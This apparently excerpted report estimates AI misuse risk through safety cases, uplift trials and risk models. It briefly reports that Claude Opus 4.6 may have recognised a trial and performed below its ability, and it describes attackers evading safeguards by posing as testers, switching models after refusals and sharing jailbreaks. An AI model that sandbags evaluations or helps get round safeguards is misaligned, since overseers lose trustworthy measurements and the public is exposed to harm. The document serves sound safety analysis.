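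Those reports are also unreliable evidence of what the group achieved. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims. It had better evidence for a hoax that tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, because a local news outlet had covered one of the events and a Polish member of the European Parliament had reacted.

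Choosing which cases to publish adds a bias in the other direction. Anthropic says it selected its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, not because they were typical. The published cases may therefore overrepresent both careless adversaries, because they are easier to catch, and dramatic ones, because developers choose to write about them. Counting the cases can't show which kind of adversary is most common.

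Developers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude, and it recommends AI for defending against the attacks it describes. This doesn't make its reports false. The 2026 report is also easier to check than the one on GTG-1002, because it lists internet addresses and domains that some of the groups used. But developers decide which failures to publish, and outsiders rarely see the logs.

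Cases that outsiders discover give some idea of what developers miss. In October 2026, the security company Straiker reported on CyberCartel, a criminal group that had used Claude, Grok and an agent from Moonshot against more than 400 organisations in Latin America. According to The Geek's *CyberCartel использовала Claude и Grok для атак на более чем 400 организаций*, the group described its attacks as work in a test environment, much as GTG-1002 had, and switched models when one refused. Anthropic blocked the group after Straiker shared its findings, but Straiker had not managed to reach Moonshot.

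Other attackers spread their work over even more services. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools, so no single developer would have seen all of the activity, which involved emergency services in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. Anthropic says it shares findings with other companies, which helps once someone has recognised part of an attack.

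Misuse of open-weight models mostly leaves no record with any developer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a program called exploit_agent that finds flaws in websites and attacks them without human direction. Google had not previously seen attackers automate the whole process, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The program used both commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines, and Google learned of it only because the attackers had left a test server exposed to the internet.

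This makes it hard to interpret a fall in recorded misuse. If a developer strengthens a filter and then catches fewer people, some users may have given up, but others may have sent the same requests to another model, as the virologists' platform did.

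## From an attacker's effort to the expected harm

Testers and criminals have eventually got past most of the safeguards they seriously attacked. A developer therefore has to decide whether a breakable safeguard stops enough attackers to make the remaining harm acceptable. Refusal rates and counts of banned accounts are not enough to decide this. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing information as a threshold, a measured level of safeguard strength that corresponds to a given level of risk.

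Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out one way to estimate the expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt as serious only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer sets a limit, such as a number of expected deaths a year, and has to show that the assistant adds less risk than that.

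### From hours of evasion to added risk

The argument has five steps:

1. Experts estimate the risk if nobody had the assistant. They need the number of attempts a year, the damage from a successful one, how long attackers keep going, and their chance of success after any given amount of time.
2. They repeat the estimate for an assistant with no safeguards, using tests of what it can do. Attackers now get further in the same time.
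3. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer records how much time each tester needs for each number of requests.
4. The developer adds that time to the attacker's schedule. Some attackers will now give up before they succeed.
5. The developer subtracts the first estimate from the result. The difference is the uplift that the assistant still gives despite its safeguards.

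Each estimate of risk uses the same formula:

annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers differ in the time they will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. (For the first step, the paper prints *p* for the unguarded assistant where its definitions require *p* for no assistant, apparently by mistake.) Safeguards delay *p* without changing *f*. If evading them takes extra time *E*, an attacker's chance of success at time *t* + *E* is what it would otherwise have been at *t*.

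Suppose an attacker using an assistant without safeguards has a 2% chance of success after 60 days, and evading safeguards would take another 120 days. With safeguards, the attacker would need 180 days for the same chance. If only one in ten would-be attackers is willing to work that long, the safeguards deny the other nine most of the assistant's benefit.

The time and money that outside testers measure are therefore informative only when compared with an attacker's persistence. For example, Clymer's novice could afford FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for a jailbreak of the two strongest services.

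### A worked example

A simpler version of the calculation, with invented figures, leaves out time and asks only what share of attackers defeat the safeguard. Out of 1,000 would-be attackers, each has a 0.002 chance of success unaided and a 0.02 chance with the model's help. If a share *q* of them get that help, then

expected successes = 1,000 × (*q* × 0.02 + (1 − *q*) × 0.002)

| Situation | Share who get the model's help | Expected successes | Added by the model |
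| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Model with no safeguard | 100% | 20 | 18 |
| Safeguard that 10% defeat | 10% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| The same safeguard after somebody shares a working method | 60% | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Check that relies on honesty | 95% | 19.1 | 17.1 |

In the third row, 100 attackers defeat the safeguard and account for 2 expected successes. The other 900 continue unaided and account for 1.8. Of these 3.8 successes, 2 would have happened without the model, so the last column excludes them. The safeguard removes 90% of the successes that the model would have added, even though 100 people get past it. The honesty-based check, which might be a question about the user's profession, removes only 5%.

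Whether 1.8 extra successes are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. A useful service may well be worth a defaced website, but nothing would justify an epidemic. If the developer's limit is 5 extra successes and the model adds 18 × *q*, the safeguard is good enough as long as no more than about 28% of attackers defeat it.

### Monitoring and repair

The safeguard in the example meets that limit until somebody shares a method of bypassing it, and then fails it badly. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the flaw. If the shared method works for *m* months of the year, and attempts are spread evenly, the model adds about 1.8 + 0.75*m* successes over the year. The total is 2.55 if the repair takes one month and 6.3 if it takes six. This developer therefore has a little over four months to repair the flaw before the total exceeds the limit.

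Clymer and colleagues use a simulation that also tracks attackers who are partway through an attempt when a universal jailbreak appears. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the limit. The developer in their safety case promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves some time to spare. But they chose the one month arbitrarily, and the three months depend on the harm taking a long time to bring about. A month is too slow if an attacker needs the model for only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. An extortion gang that wants help with one stage of a break-in may well need the model for only that long.

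The developer can only repair flaws it knows about. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release, and can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and retrains its filters on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester works for 20 hours and triggers three bans, and a new account takes 30 hours to get, the recorded effort is 110 hours.

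A ban is a small penalty when identity checks are weak. The operator who resold Claude to virologists in blocked countries, for example, was back within days of being banned.

### What trials with people have measured

In the worked example, the model makes an attacker ten times as likely to succeed. A developer could replace that invented figure with evidence from human uplift trials, in which some people work with a model and others without one.

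Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers, so the trial is relevant to the second step of the safety case, the risk from an unguarded model.

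Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 people without them, the internet group (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

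The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no effect or a modest one, but a tenfold effect looks very unlikely. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

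For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. With that ratio instead of 10, the unguarded model in the worked example would raise expected successes from 2 to about 2.6, so even a perfect safeguard could prevent only about 0.6. With a ratio of 2.35, it could prevent 2.7.

Models helped much more in a study that took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four test sets that the experts had also taken without AI.

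Few people took part. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without, and 47 people with a technical background mostly did one programming task each.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap:

- An exam question already contains the right technical terms. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask, and then to find the right materials in a list that included irrelevant ones.
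- Some laboratory skill is physical. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.
- Models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not be able to recognise a wrong answer.
- One correct answer counts as a success in an exam. To complete the core tasks, a person had to get every step right.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people find information, plan, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Zhang and colleagues' long virology task supports this. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of what a model would have contributed.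 An omitted section of the instructions and some refusals also affected the task.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely reduce misuse. But the percentage counts people who didn't mention a problem, and it doesn't show how a service would respond if someone spent weeks asking for help with an actual attack.

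Both trials used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several generations of models have been released since. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer of the errors that hindered their participants. Users may also have become better at getting help from models.

Evidence about newer models is thin. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), measured uplift over the whole chain of steps to a biological attack remains low and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. It dipped for Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because the model recognised that it was in a trial and performed below its ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3 with planning a biological attack.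 The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledges a small sample and a significant outlier. A trial with those problems can easily miss an effect, so the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion.

A rise in laboratory success also doesn't translate directly into a rise in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions by biology experts and by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They expected that if a repeat of the Hong trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Someone who can do the laboratory work still has to obtain the materials, avoid the police and want to cause an outbreak.

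### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

The worked example subtracts the 2 successes that would happen anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone making a claim about the danger of open-weight models should do the same. They call the result marginal risk, which is the extra risk to society compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model's explanation of something dangerous adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well.

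Kapoor and colleagues' method starts by naming the threat and the people behind it. The analyst then describes the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, and how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They stress that the six could still be correct, but were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

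The method gave different results for different harms. For sexual images of people who had not consented, open models added considerable risk, because they made it easy for non-experts to produce pictures of a specific person. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low, partly because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way. That judgement is now out of date, because the attack program that Google found in November 2026 ran partly on models on the attackers' own machines.

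The choice of comparison can change the result as much as the safeguard does. Suppose that in the worked example anyone can already download a model that gives attackers a 0.015 chance of success. There would then be 15 successes without the new model, instead of 2.

| Compared with | Added by the new model unguarded | Added with a safeguard that 10% defeat | Prevented by the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
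| No model | 18 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| An open model already available | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Both rows can be correct, because they measure different things. The second is the right one for a developer deciding whether to release this model today, but it leaves out the 13 successes that the earlier open model added.

The comparison can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a test on the day of release can't determine how much harm an open-weight model will cause, because people may retrain it later. It recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new comparison. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

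### Risk models with published estimates

Some researchers have quantified the whole chain from a model's abilities to the harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people who could carry out such an attack by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti wrote the report at the research organisation GovAI and is also a senior author of the Hong trial.

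| Estimate | Baseline | With future AI help and no safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, according to 11 reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The right-hand column is conditional on a trial showing that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and on experts judging AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Hong and colleagues saw no such increase with 2025 models.

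*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters, reached a similar result for a broader risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several specified abilities. The agreement between the two studies only weakly supports either one, because both rely on expert judgement about an event with hardly any precedent.

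For hacking, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason.

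The two decreases probably reflect the estimation method more than hackers' behaviour. Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the models, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and an AI playing five invented experts made the rest. The AI sometimes gave a much narrower range than the baseline, which removed the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average. For ransomware, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in harm than the AI did, and the two predictions could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and publish them so that critics can identify which ones are wrong.

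### Where the inputs are weak

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. They also warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. It therefore helps to know which errors matter most.

**The number of attackers.** Nobody has a list of would-be attackers, and Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many attackers there are, than about probabilities. For epidemics, Righetti assumes that between 1 in 100 million and 3 in 10 million of the people able to make a virus would try in a given year, but these rates are too low for any dataset to confirm.

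If the worked example had 10,000 attackers instead of 1,000, every figure for successes would be ten times as large, and the model would add 18 successes despite the safeguard. The safeguard would still prevent 90% of the successes the model would otherwise add. A developer can therefore be more confident about the share of harm a safeguard prevents than about the amount that remains, although a limit on risk applies to the amount that remains. The model may also attract people who would not have tried without it. The safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts, so the developer would have to set that number high enough to include theirs.

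The safeguard that adds 120 days works only against people who would give up before day 180. About a quarter of the American terrorist plots with usable dates took more than 285 days to prepare, so those plotters might have kept going past day 180.

The people who keep going are probably also more capable than average. Suppose that the 100 who defeat the safeguard in the worked example each have a 0.01 chance of success unaided and a 0.05 chance with the model, while the averages for all 1,000 stay the same. The model then adds 4 successes despite the safeguard, instead of 1.8. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, partly because organised groups can pool their skills and insiders can bypass checks that stop a lone outsider.

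**Rare extreme harms.** An average can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen. Suppose that out of 100 successful attacks, 99 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, nearly all of it from the one extreme case. With 1.8 extra successes a year, such a case would occur about once in 55 years. A developer could see only minor incidents for a decade and wrongly conclude that its estimate had been far too high. In Murray's ransomware model, the human experts' average was higher than three-quarters of the outcomes they considered possible.

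A red team that doesn't try hard makes a safeguard look better than it is. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large bonuses for success, replace the weakest, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. They would also tell testers how good each answer is, which gives them an advantage over novices, who are poor judges of this. When participants who had access to models in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

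Paying a small red team well doesn't make up for the much larger number of attackers. If each of 1,000 attackers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a method that anyone could use, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. A red team of 20 equally able people would have a 2% chance. To match the attackers, the developer would need 20 people who were each about 50 times as likely to find the method, or would have to open the test to many more people and keep it running after release.
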